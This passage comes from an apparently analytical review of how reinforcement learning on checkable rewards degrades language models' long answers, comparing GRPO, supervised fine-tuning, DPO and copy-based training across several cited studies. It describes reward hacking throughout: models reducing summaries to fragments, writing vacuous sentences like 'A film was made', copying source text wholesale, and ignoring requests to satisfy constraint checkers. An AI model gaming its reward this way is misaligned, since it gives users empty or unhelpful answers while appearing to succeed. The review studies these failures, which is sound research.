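If the trained model was tested with its system prompt, it had to be concise and the original model did not. A fair comparison would give the original model the same system prompt, but the paper reports no such test. The result would still show that the trained model failed under the prompt it was trained with, though not how much of the failure came from training. That failure would be a serious problem for anyone who intends to use the model with that prompt.

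If the system prompt was omitted, the case against the training is much stronger. The model would then have answered "Comedy clubs" to a request for a summary with nothing in the prompt encouraging brevity, which would be direct evidence that a habit learned on short questions had spread to a different kind of request.

The conference version of the study prints the summarisation request next to the output and shows no system prompt. This doesn't establish that the model had none, because Si and colleagues print the full method's output under the same request, and that model did have a system prompt.

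Even a concise summary is normally a sentence, and the simplification prompt for the baseline models requires the core meaning to stay intact. The original Llama model, given the same system prompt, is unlikely to reply to these requests with bare names, but only a test could rule that out.

Even a clean comparison would not show whether the model had lost its ability to write long answers, as Si and colleagues put it, or had merely stopped using it. The ability may remain, since the model in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments could still solve the puzzles when it appeared to fail completely. Asking the plain GRPO model for several complete sentences, or giving it an example of a good summary, would help distinguish these possibilities. Its reasoning text might also help, but the published examples show only the answers, even though the system prompt asks for reasoning first. A model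 that reasoned through the whole article and then wrote "Comedy clubs" would have a different problem from one whose reasoning never mentioned writing a summary.

### Supervised fine-tuning on the same questions

The supervised model is the closest thing to a test of whether reinforcement learning itself caused the problem. If short answers alone were enough to ruin long-form writing, this model's long-form writing should have been poor too.

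Its FaithScore fell only slightly, from 64.2 to 62.2 on XSum, from 77.1 to 74.2 on WikiLarge and from 58.5 to 55.3 on CLAPNQ. The same training lowered a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average over the three sets by more, from 60.8 to 54.6. The supervised models probably still wrote sentences, since Si and colleagues report these scores as ordinary results, with no N/A, and would presumably have noticed if these models had also replied in fragments.

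That argument is indirect, and the missing QualityScore would be a better guide, because a FaithScore can look normal even if the outputs have become shorter or less useful. The evidence is enough to conclude that supervised training on short answers didn't visibly lower the FaithScore, but not that the supervised models still wrote good summaries.

Context-DPO, an earlier method, gave a similar result. It also trains only on short answers, applying DPO to pairs of faithful and unfaithful ones. When Si and colleagues reproduced it on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average FaithScore was 67.5, slightly above the original model's 66.6. It too has no reported QualityScore.

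It is unclear whether reinforcement learning caused the collapse or whether the other methods are safer. Reinforcement learning could plausibly be the cause, because exact match penalises a correct full sentence, while imitation only makes the bare phrase more likely. But supervised fine-tuning also pushes the model towards bare phrases, since every answer it imitates is one. In their work on forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning generally does less damage to other abilities.

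The comparison also changes more than the training method. Si and colleagues tested the supervised and Context-DPO models as baselines, with prompts that didn't ask for concise answers. If they tested the plain GRPO model with its system prompt, the difference in prompts could explain some of the contrast. The amount of training may also have differed. At the settings reported for the full method, two passes through the data with seven samples per question would mean scoring about 140,000 outputs. Si and colleagues don't give the corresponding schedule for supervised fine-tuning.

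The supervised model had a different weakness. Learning to imitate short answers raised its accuracy on clean passages with a made-up answer, from 58.2% to 70.3% on ConFiQA and from 45.2% to 65.7% on CNQ, but lowered it on noisy passages, from 44.8% to 21.0% on FollowRAG. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. Choosing supervised fine-tuning to protect long-form writing might therefore reduce accuracy on noisy passages.

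The full CANOE method used the same short questions and GRPO-style updates, but the long answers it produced scored higher for quality than those of the original model. So neither the short questions nor reinforcement learning makes the collapse inevitable.

### One model

All the published numbers for plain GRPO come from a single 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Si and colleagues generated its answers twice for each task and averaged the scores, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training. They mention other models only in their general remark about early experiments, without giving figures.

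Other models might behave differently. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model started with a QualityScore of 64.6 on CLAPNQ, well above Llama's 39.2, so it may have had a stronger habit of writing full answers to questions. That habit could protect it, or the reward could weaken the habit anyway. Si and colleagues trained this Qwen model with their full method and with supervised fine-tuning, but they report no version trained with plain GRPO.

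The results also cover only the end of training. Exact match on short questions may have reached most of its final value well before the long answers deteriorated, in which case stopping early would have kept much of the benefit. Alternatively, the two may have changed together from the start. Scoring a few hundred summaries at regular intervals during training would have shown which happened and revealed the problem long before the final evaluation.

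## What training on checkable answers does to instruction following and answer length elsewhere

Developers train many language models on questions with checkable answers, especially in mathematics. If this training generally reduced long answers to fragments, other researchers should have seen it. Some have found shorter answers or more ignored instructions, but others have found better writing. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes how far such training transfers as "actively debated".

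### Shorter answers that a judge preferred

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO. They varied the prompts and the reward and kept the rest of the training recipe nearly constant. Each run used 5,000 prompts: competition mathematics problems, questions on many subjects (mostly scientific), chat requests, or a mixture. The reward came either from a verifier, which compared the final answer with a stored one, or from a learned reward model, which scored the whole response.

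On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 open-ended requests, the median answer was 668 tokens long before training. After training with a verifier, it was 434 to 440 tokens, about a third shorter.

Answers became shorter, but one of 430 tokens is still several paragraphs long, unlike the two-word answer "Comedy clubs." Quality did not fall with length. A judge model compared each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo, and the length-adjusted win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9% after training on mathematics and to 35.1% after training on the multi-subject questions. On Arena-Hard, another open-ended test, the win rate rose from 26.5% to about 65% in both runs.

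The starting model wrote poorly, however, because it had no instruction tuning. About a quarter of its Arena-Hard answers reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after mathematics training. Much of the improvement may come from learning to finish an answer. The median Arena-Hard answer grew from 613 to 734 tokens in that run, so whether answers got shorter depended on the test.

The verifier does not seem to have caused the shorter AlpacaEval answers either. When Yin and colleagues used the same mathematics problems in the same order but replaced the verifier with the reward model, the median answer length fell even further, to 400 tokens. When they used the reward model with chat requests instead, it rose to 729.

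The form of the checked answer may explain why no fragments appeared. The prompts told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a marked box, and the verifier checked only the box. Extra explanation therefore did not lower the reward, and the model kept writing full solutions during training. By contrast, the plain GRPO run of Si and colleagues applied exact match to the whole answer.

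### Rewards that leave out the request

A failure much closer to the ballet example occurs in training on constraints that a program can check, such as a word count or a required keyword. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, used 95,373 prompts, each of which combined a request with one to five such constraints. For constraints $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and an output $y$, the reward was

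$$r(c,y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i(c_i,y),$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if the output satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 otherwise. The request itself doesn't appear in the formula, so an output can earn full reward without answering it.

Yoon and colleagues ran GRPO with this reward in five settings: one model in a single mode, and two models both with and without reasoning. On average across the five, the score for satisfying constraints rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, went from 485 tokens per answer to 152, and its quality rating fell from 3.98 to 2.16.

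Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the models had satisfied the constraints both before and after training. Satisfying a constraint may leave less room for a good answer, but that alone can't explain the loss. The rating prompt counts depth, which puts short answers at a disadvantage. However, the trained models also beat their starting versions in only 14 of 45 comparisons on three other benchmarks that use written criteria.

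Unlike the ballet model, these models failed on the kind of prompt they saw in training. The requests were varied and many called for long answers, but this variety didn't prevent the failure because the reward didn't depend on it. The same was true of the prompt templates of Lu and colleagues.

This training also applied the KL penalty to prompts that call for long answers, where it should help most. Raising the coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 brought Qwen3-1.7B's quality back to 3.98. But its constraint score was then 23.0, barely above the 22.2 it had before training, so the penalty protected quality mainly by limiting how much the model learned.

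A change to the reward worked better. Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF, has the model write two answers before training, one with the constraints and one without. It then measures how likely the starting model is to write each one in response to the request alone. During training, an output that satisfies at least one constraint earns a bonus of 0.1 if its likelihood lies between these two values. An output above the upper value earns nothing.

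With CALIF, average quality was 4.59 and the constraint score was 34.6, so preserving quality meant losing over half of the gain in constraints. The upper limit matters because a model can raise likelihood by repeating itself. When the researchers simply gave more reward for higher likelihood, Qwen3-1.7B wrote repetitive answers averaging 1,677 tokens, with a quality rating of 1.91. Short and long answers can be equally bad, so length alone is a poor test for this kind of damage.

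Released models show signs of the same problem. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after reinforcement learning, and in each case the constraint score was higher afterward and quality was lower. The training also included other tasks, so the comparison can't show that the constraint reward caused the drop in quality.

### Reasoning before the answer

Models trained on checkable answers usually write out their reasoning before answering, and this can weaken instruction following even without any change to the model's weights. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, prompting them either to answer directly or to reason step by step first. On IFEval, a benchmark of simple checkable constraints, reasoning lowered accuracy for 13 of 14 models. On ComplexBench, which combines constraints in more complicated ways, it lowered accuracy for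 all of them, though sometimes by only a tenth of a point.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Si and colleagues used for their plain GRPO run, had one of the larger drops. Its IFEval accuracy fell from 75.2% to 59.0% when the only change was a prompt telling it to reason, but it lost only 0.9 points on ComplexBench. The system prompt for the plain GRPO run also called for reasoning first, which is another reason to test the original model with that prompt.

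Li and colleagues propose that reasoning diverts the model's attention from the constraints. Attention weights measure how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it writes the next one. The researchers averaged the weights on the words that stated the constraints and compared answers written with and without reasoning. In a small Qwen model, attention to these words usually fell after reasoning, and it fell further when reasoning made the answer worse. This is a correlation, and only an experiment that directly changed the attention could show that the drop caused the errors.

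The errors also differed from those of the ballet model. Reasoning often led models to add unwanted text, such as a comment after a quotation or English in an answer that should have been entirely in another language. Reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain one-word summaries, though it could still make a model more likely to miss part of an instruction.

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, suggest a related mechanism in which long reasoning puts more distance between the instruction and the answer. Their benchmark, MathIF, adds one to three constraints, such as a word limit or a ban on commas, to each of 420 mathematics problems. The best of 23 reasoning models satisfied every constraint on only 50.7% of the problems.

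They also trained four base models with GRPO on mathematics problems. After training, all four satisfied every constraint on fewer problems out of 420. Three of the drops were small, between 2 and 8 problems, but Qwen2.5-7B fell from 67 problems to 44. A small extra reward for using the special markers around the reasoning brought it back to 61.

In another set of runs, Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with different limits on response length. A correct answer earned no reward if the response exceeded the limit.

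| Length limit in training | Problems with every constraint satisfied (of 420) | Average accuracy on mathematics tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 72 | 36.1% |
| 1,000 tokens | 80 | 28.7% |
| 2,000 tokens | 69 | 36.3% |
| 4,000 tokens | 71 | 40.0% |
| 8,000 tokens | 60 | 39.8% |

Fu and colleagues interpret this as a steady decline in instruction following as the limit rises. The two ends of the table fit that interpretation, but the middle is flat, and chance could easily shift a count near 70 by about 8. The runs do show that reinforcement learning on checkable answers does not always reduce instruction following, since the model with the tightest limit did slightly better than before.

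These runs don't separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning at test time, because a model trained with a higher limit probably also reasons for longer when tested. Testing all the models with the same amount of reasoning would separate the two effects.

Fu and colleagues also ran two experiments that did not change any weights. When they forced a model to keep reasoning by repeatedly adding the word "Wait", it satisfied fewer constraints. When they repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B satisfied every constraint on 59.3% of problems instead of 43.8%, although its mathematical accuracy fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. The model could evidently still follow many of the instructions it had been ignoring. But repeating the constraints also reminds the model of them, so this doesn't prove that the distance between the constraints and the answer was the problem.

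Li and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and how well models followed instructions. Fu and colleagues did find one, but problem difficulty could explain it, since harder mathematics problems tend to need longer reasoning and models also followed fewer constraints on the hardest problems. The experiment with "Wait" is better evidence that length has an effect because it changed the amount of reasoning directly.

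Reasoning lowers accuracy in some models and raises it in others. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), the BAAI FlagEval Team tested a wide range of models on 57 new prompts with checkable constraints, running each prompt four times. Accuracy fell with reasoning in Claude Sonnet 4, from 75.0% to 70.6%, and was lower in DeepSeek-R1 (64.9%) than in DeepSeek-V3 (67.5%). But it rose from 62.7% to 75.9% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 70.2% with minimal reasoning to 88.6% with the most in GPT-5. Each prompt accounts for about 1.8 points, so both losses are equivalent to fewer than three prompts.

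More of the models did worse with reasoning in multi-turn conversations. The team read some of the reasoning and found that the models usually recalled the earlier constraints but didn't apply them in the answer. Inattention to the instruction can't fully explain these cases.

### Caution that carries over to long answers

Training on short questions might also help with long answers. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B and MiMo-7B to avoid unsupported statements. On short questions, the reward was 1 for an exact match, 0.1 for declining to answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a badly formatted one. Guessing therefore had a higher expected reward than declining only if the guess had more than a 10% chance of being right. The data included mathematics problems with no solution, for which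 declining was the right response.

The trained Qwen model declined to answer about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a long-form test of factual accuracy, and the MiMo model declined about 20%. Wang and colleagues conclude that caution learned on short questions generalised to long answers.

Their design can't establish this, because the training also included long-form questions, with a reward of

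$$R=c-0.2f-0.2d.$$

Here $c$ is 1 if every claim in the answer has support and 0 otherwise, $f$ is 1 for formatting faults such as garbled text, and $d$ runs from 0 for a detailed answer to 1 for a bare one. The grading prompt treats disclaimers as needing no support. A refusal could therefore get $c=1$ and score about 0.8, which directly encourages refusals on long questions. Training on the short questions alone would show whether the caution transfers, but Wang and colleagues don't report such a run.

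The same reward helps explain why the answers became less detailed. Suppose each claim has a 90% chance of being supported, independently of the others. The average reward is then 0.46 for an answer with four claims and 0.35 for a more detailed one with ten. If the chance rises to 98%, the averages are 0.72 and 0.82, so adding detail increases the reward only when the model is very reliable.

In the main runs, the average number of claims per answer fell on all three long-form tests. With the Qwen model, it fell from 8.5 to 4.2 on questions about a supplied document, while the share of answers with no unsupported claim rose from 47.1% to 79.4%. Some of this gain may come from refusals, since an answer with no claims counts as correct.

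Wang and colleagues tried two other ways to encourage detail. Rewarding the model when a judge found its answer more informative than the original model's barely changed the number of claims. Rewarding it according to the number of claims produced longer answers, but with the lowest accuracy of the methods they compared. With either method, a developer still has to choose how much detail to give up for accuracy.

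Their other finding on refusals is evidence against transfer. In a separate run, only half of the training prompts included an instruction to reply "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When the researchers removed this instruction from the test prompts, the model stopped recognising unanswerable questions altogether, so the habit had stayed tied to the instruction.

More often, training on checkable answers makes models less cautious. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 factual questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. A reward that gives 0 for both a refusal and a wrong answer would encourage guessing, because a guess can't score lower than a refusal and may score higher. But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model also went from 2,492 unanswered questions to 76 after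 supervised training on reasoning examples, so reinforcement learning isn't the only cause.

Tu and colleagues argue in a position paper that training with verifiable rewards has hidden drawbacks, including weaker instruction following, but that these are neither inevitable nor unique to such training. Their evidence for weaker instruction following comes partly from Li and colleagues, whose main experiment changed the prompt rather than the training. Tu and colleagues' advice that developers should either reward instruction following directly or test it separately is sounder.

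### Which conditions decide the outcome

The best controlled evidence concerns the reward and the prompts. The table shows how Yin and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-4B-Base did on AlpacaEval.

| Training prompts | Reward | Win rate, adjusted for length | Median length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verifier | 29.9% | 434–440 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 34.3% | 400 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 35.1% | 434–440 |
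| Many subjects | Reward model | 47.8% | 528 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 54.0% | 665 |
| Chat | Reward model | 61.2% | 729 |

A reward for the whole response added only 4.4 points on mathematics prompts but 12.7 on the multi-subject questions, presumably because correct answers to those questions can vary more in quality. Changing the reward without changing the prompts may therefore achieve little.

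The chat run, trained on open-ended requests, did almost as well on checkable questions as the mathematics run with a verifier, scoring 79.2% on a standard mathematics test against 79.8%. *DR Tulu* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on long-form prompts alone raised scores on short questions by 3.3 points.

The form of the answer can matter even when all the answers are short. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions that called for a multiple-choice letter, a short text answer or a ranked list. AlphaMed, another group's model, started from the same Qwen model and was trained on multiple-choice questions by reinforcement learning. A grading model scored the short answers and lists on whether the right answer was present.

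| Training | Multiple choice | Short answers | Lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, multiple choice | 39.3% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, short answers | 36.8% | 25.2% | 3.6% |
| AlphaMed | 40.5% | 9.5% | 19.3% |
| Supervised, short answers | 37.7% | 46.6% | 51.2% |
| Supervised, lists | 10.7% | 1.2% | 48.9% |

The model almost lost the ability to give lists after reinforcement learning on short answers, but kept it after reinforcement learning on multiple-choice questions. This looks like the ballet model's failure, but the short-answer model also got worse at short answers, which it had trained on. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, such as a mismatch between the training and test prompts.

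AlphaMed did badly on both of the other forms despite starting from the same model and learning from the same multiple-choice training set, so the form of the answer can't be the only thing that matters. The problem also occurs without reinforcement learning, since the model that learned to imitate lists kept producing them when the prompt required something else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) even finds that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics generalise much better to other tasks than models trained by supervised fine-tuning.

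How much a model can lose depends on how well it followed instructions before this training. Yin and colleagues repeated their verifier runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, and its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 20.8% to about 23%. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on chat requests and then on mathematics with a verifier. The mathematics training lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 61.2% to 52.2%, but its Arena-Hard score stayed at about 80%. When the later training used multi-subject questions instead, the AlpacaEval win rate fell by less than a point. Training on checkable answers can therefore make a model that writes well somewhat worse, but none of these runs came close to collapse, even without a KL penalty.

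The most plausible explanation for the difference is how the reward treats the text around the result. Training did little harm when the model could explain itself freely around a checked result. It did serious harm when the reward did not depend on the request, and it probably also does serious harm when any extra word makes a correct answer count as wrong. The experiments allow only an indirect comparison between checking a marked final answer and requiring an exact match on the whole answer, because they also differ in their models, questions and prompts. None of them tested how well models summarize or simplify a supplied passage after training on short answers.

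## Why a reward for supported sentences also pays for copying

A model can also learn to copy when its training contains no short-answer questions. Pham and colleagues trained models to write long answers from passages, using the share of supported sentences as the reward. They instructed the models in the prompt to write in their own words. After plain GRPO, 81.0% of one model's test answers contained no sentence the model had written itself.

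### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

A sentence's copy share includes only verbatim matches of at least five words. The sentence counts as copied if that share is 50% or more, and as authored otherwise. A copied sentence can therefore include a few of the model's own words, which may be wrong, and an authored sentence can be a close paraphrase.

Some authored sentences add almost no information. Pham and colleagues call a sentence vacuous if the checker still accepts it when given the question instead of the passages. "The song was released" is vacuous in an answer to a question about a song, because the question already implies it. They call a sentence grounded if the model authored it, it isn't vacuous and the passages support it. A faithfulness reward should produce more grounded sentences, but the share of supported sentences counts copied, vacuous and grounded sentences alike.

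### The reward as a function of copying

Suppose that a share $\rho$ of an answer's sentences are copied. Let $s_c$ be the share of these that the checker accepts, and $s_a$ the share of authored sentences that it accepts. Copied sentences contribute $\rho s_c$ to the reward and authored sentences contribute $(1-\rho)s_a$, so

$$R=\rho s_c+(1-\rho)s_a=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

If the checker accepts copied sentences more often than ones the model writes itself, the reward rises linearly as copying increases, even if the model gets no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

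To measure the two rates, Pham and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from four models before training, on four datasets. One dataset was ASQA, which consists of factual questions that call for long answers. There the checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B authored and 4.2% of those it copied. This gives

$$R=0.847+0.111\rho.$$

Increasing $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the reward from about 0.87 to 0.94. To get the same gain from better writing while $\rho$ stays at 0.2, the model would have to cut its rate of unsupported authored sentences from 15.3% to about 7%. Copying is probably much easier to learn, because the text is already in the prompt.

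In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the checker rejected authored sentences more often than copied ones, by a factor of 1.8 to 8.1. The gap was widest on ELI5, a set of questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. There, the checker rejected 23.9% of Qwen3.5-9B's authored sentences and 3.0% of its copied ones, which makes the line nearly twice as steep as on ASQA. The incentive to copy is therefore strongest on ELI5, even though copying is least likely to answer the question there, because answers usually have to be composed from scattered material.

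### A better checker would not solve this

The gap could come from a flaw in the checker. Checkers of this kind tend to accept a statement that shares many words with its source, even when the source doesn't support it. Two other checkers found the same gap in 31 of 32 comparisons, but they may share the flaw.

Human labels are better evidence. In RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, people marked the words that the source did not support. Across 131,087 sentences, Pham and colleagues found errors in 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones. The error rate fell steadily from 13.7% in the tenth of sentences with the least copying to 0.6% in the tenth with the most.

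So copied sentences are more faithful, and the checker is largely right to prefer them. In the Sudoku experiment of Pang and colleagues, by contrast, the policy exploited grids that the classifier had learned to label wrongly. Here the problem is what the reward counts, so even a perfect checker would give copying a higher reward.

The labels don't prove that copying a particular sentence would have prevented an error. Models may copy when a passage states the answer plainly and use their own words for harder points that draw on several passages. A model that copied everything might have to leave out the harder points. The reward would not reflect these omissions, because it doesn't measure whether an answer is complete.

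Even among sentences that weren't copied, the checker accepted more of those that closely resembled the passages. Pham and colleagues divided authored, non-vacuous sentences into thirds by similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. The checker accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A model that changed a few words in a copied sentence would therefore keep much of the advantage of copying.

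Even in samples from the untrained models, answers with more copying earned more reward than answers to the same question with less copying. This held for every model and dataset. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to one question, so it can reinforce copying from the first update.

### What the models learned

Pham and colleagues trained two models with plain GRPO, without a KL penalty, on 3,689 questions from ASQA and RAGTruth. The table shows both models' results on ASQA test questions. All figures except length are percentages.

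| Measure | Qwen3.5-9B before | Qwen3.5-9B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 87.1 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 99.8 |
| Copy share | 38.8 | 72.8 | 45.5 | 4.6 |
| Words per answer | 73.5 | 13.7 | 24.0 | 7.6 |
| Answers with no authored sentence | 15.4 | 81.0 | 47.9 | 5.2 |
| Vacuous share of supported authored sentences | 21.5 | 18.1 | 25.8 | 58.9 |
| Exact match | 45.5 | 27.6 | 35.2 | 0.5 |

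Exact match on ASQA tests whether the stored short answers appear anywhere in the text, so answering in a full sentence does not lower the score. The fall from 45.5% to 27.6% means that Qwen's answers lost much of the information the questions asked for, while the reward came close to its maximum.

More copying explains only part of the rise in reward. At the original acceptance rates, even answers copied in full would have averaged 95.8%, three points below the final score. The model must also have become more selective about what it included, and the drop in answer length from 74 words to 14 fits this.

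If every sentence has the same chance of being supported, an answer with one sentence has the same expected reward as an answer with ten, so the reward doesn't by itself favour short answers. Under the all-or-nothing FaithScore of Si and colleagues, by contrast, each extra sentence adds risk. But sentences differ in how likely they are to be supported, and a model can raise its average reward by keeping only the safest. Qwen's answers shrank within the first quarter of training, and its copy share had passed 70% by the midpoint.

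Llama-3.1-8B nearly stopped copying and instead wrote sentences that conveyed almost nothing, most often "A film was made." and "A song was released." These earned almost full reward, since the reward favours any text the checker is unlikely to reject, copied or not. With only one run per model, it is unclear whether the difference between models comes from the models themselves or from chance events early in training.

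Like the "Ballet" model's outputs, the Llama outputs contain little information, even though the training questions needed long answers. Training on long-form tasks therefore doesn't prevent near-empty answers if those answers still earn the reward.

### One advantage for a whole answer

GRPO adds a further problem because it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. Pham and colleagues illustrate this with two answers of three sentences each:

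| Answer | Sentences | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two grounded, one copied and supported | 1 | +1 |
| B | Two grounded, one unsupported | 2/3 | −1 |

The average reward is 5/6 and the standard deviation is 1/6, which gives the advantages in the last column. The update makes the copied sentence in answer A more likely and both grounded sentences in answer B less likely. If the model had left out the unsupported sentence, answer B would also have earned 1. Its two grounded sentences would then have had an advantage of 0 instead of −1, and the update would not have made them less likely.

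The reward also favors copying in real samples. Pham and colleagues calculated whether GRPO would make each sentence more or less likely, using answers sampled before training. Among sentences with a nonzero advantage, the advantage was positive for 72.0% of copied sentences, 75.5% of grounded sentences, 58.8% of vacuous sentences, and 20.7% of authored sentences that were neither vacuous nor supported.

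Grounded sentences do slightly better than copied ones in this count, but copying probably spreads anyway because a sentence the model writes itself may turn out not to be grounded. Authored sentences as a whole, whether grounded, vacuous or unsupported, have a positive advantage in about 61% of cases, compared with 72% for copied sentences, so copying is safer on average. This count covers only the direction of each push, and the size also matters.

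Giving each sentence its own advantage would keep an unsupported sentence from lowering the advantage of the supported sentences around it. It would not remove the incentive to copy, because a copied sentence that the passages support would still receive full credit.

### The case for deliberate copying

Some researchers regard copying as the solution. In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025; ICLR 2026), Long, Wu and colleagues train models to build answers largely from the words of the source. They argue that each rewording can introduce an error, and that copied text is itself evidence that an answer is faithful to the source. They are especially concerned with medicine, where a patient may be unable to spot an unfaithful paraphrase.

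They also start from RAGTruth. In its answers from six models, the models that copied more made fewer unsupported statements. The two groups therefore agree that copied text contains fewer errors. Pham and colleagues object that this reliability comes from the source and doesn't show whether the model can write faithfully. That objection may not matter much to a reader who only wants a correct statement.

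To create training examples, Long and colleagues prompted a model to answer questions in three ways that copy heavily from the source. The first extracts relevant sentences and puts them in order, the second adds short linking phrases between them, and the third revises a draft until it reuses enough of the source. They filtered the answers for faithfulness, copying, relevance to the question and fluency, then used DPO to train models to prefer the best copied answer over alternatives. The procedure needed only 365 questions with their passages.

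The trained models' accuracy on the counterfactual questions in FaithEval was 92.8% for Llama-3-8B, 89.3% for Mistral-7B and 92.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, between 12.2 and 24.5 points above the next best method. Part of this lead may come from familiarity with the test, since 241 of the 365 training questions were from FaithEval, though Long and colleagues excluded those from the evaluation. But the Llama-3-8B model also scored between 80.9% and 86.8% on the three counterfactual parts of ConFiQA, which it had not seen in training.

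The accuracy prompt told the model to output only a single option letter, so these scores don't measure long answers. In one respect this strengthens the case for copying, because a model can't raise its score on such a test by pasting in text. Training on copied answers seems to have made the models rely more on the passage in general.

Both the copied text and the answers added to the training data improved the model's scores. Where a correct answer was available, Long and colleagues added it to the end of the preferred response and added wrong answers to some of the rejected ones. Without this step, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Removing the heavily copied responses also lowered the scores.

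The evidence on longer outputs is weaker. When the Llama-3-8B model reasoned step by step, its answers contained the stored FaithEval answer 37.2% of the time, compared with 34.2% for the original model when prompted to rely on the passage. The median length was 126 tokens, compared with 199 for the prompted model. About 84% of its tokens matched the source, up from 55%. This measure isn't comparable with copy share because it counts even single shared words. Long and colleagues report no reader ratings.

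Still, 126 tokens is far more than the 14 words that Qwen3.5-9B wrote after plain GRPO. The comparison is rough because the models, prompts and test questions differ, but it suggests that heavy copying can occur without reducing an answer to a fragment. The filters for relevance and fluency may have helped, since the reward for supported sentences includes neither.

The benefits also depended on whether the source contained a clear answer. On medical questions where experts had readily agreed, training raised the Llama-3-8B model's accuracy from 75.5% to 86.9%. On questions where they had disagreed at first, its accuracy rose only from 48.9% to 51.3%, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell slightly. Long and colleagues explain that the source passages for these disputed questions may contain no sentence that settles them. They also warn that a model that copies will reproduce errors in its source.

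### What readers find useful

Early evidence on this comes from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). People rated answers to 1,450 questions, written with citations by four search engines. Bing Chat had the most accurate citations, with 89.5% supporting their statements, but the lowest rating for usefulness, 4.34 out of 5. YouChat had the least accurate citations (63.6%) and the highest usefulness rating (4.62). Across the four systems, the correlation between citation accuracy and usefulness was −0.96.

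Liu and colleagues suspected that copying was responsible. Systems whose text was closer to the cited pages also had more accurate citations, with a correlation of 0.80. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution, which were accurate and well cited but didn't answer the question.

Four systems are too few to establish a general relationship, and they differed in many other ways. Their usefulness ratings spanned only 0.28 points, and a high rating doesn't mean that an answer was correct, because a fluent but false answer can seem useful. The audit dates from early 2023 and is a poor guide to current search engines, but the Bing example shows why support alone is not enough.

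Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*. GPT-4 answered 480 questions using quotations from sources, then revised each answer in several ways. In one revision, it paraphrased the quotations without leaving anything out. In another, it could shorten them, combine them and draw conclusions, but could not go beyond what they supported. In a third, it could add new information. People then rated the answers and checked their citations.

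As the answers moved away from quotation, they became more useful and fluent but took longer to check. Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the time needed to verify a sentence. Among the revisions, usefulness improved most when GPT-4 could condense the material and draw conclusions. The answers it wrote this way are closest to the grounded sentences that Pham and colleagues want to reward.

The saving in checking time applies to quotations with quotation marks and a citation. Long and colleagues asked for neither in the prompts they used to create copied answers, and rewarding a model for the share of supported sentences doesn't encourage it to add them. Unmarked copying may be as faithful as quotation, but it is harder to verify because readers have to search the source to find out which words were copied.

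### Which uses favour quotation

Quotation is most justified when a mistake would be serious, the reader intends to check the answer, and a sentence in the source answers the question. This can be true of advice on taking a medicine, if the source gives clear instructions. Worledge and colleagues likewise recommend staying close to quotation in high-stakes settings that need frequent checking. In their survey of 200 people, respondents preferred ordinary search engines to chatbots without citations for such questions.

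Even there, quotation has a drawback. When asked how often a person with diabetes should check their blood sugar, GPT-4 answered with a string of nine quotations, including a description of how a test strip works. The condensed version gave the main advice in four sentences. Raters found paraphrases no more useful than quotations on medical questions in general, but they preferred the condensed answers.

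The case for letting a model use its own words is strongest when the task is to simplify. When Worledge and colleagues asked for explanations suitable for a third-grader, paraphrases were more useful than quotations, and condensed answers were more useful than paraphrases.

Questions that combine several facts are also better answered in the model's own words than with quotations. One such question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer described both films and both directors but didn't state that the directors came from different countries. A reward for supported sentences would give this answer the highest score because every sentence was correct.

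Summaries fall in between. They can include copied sentences, but a summary of a longer argument often has to connect points that are far apart in the source.

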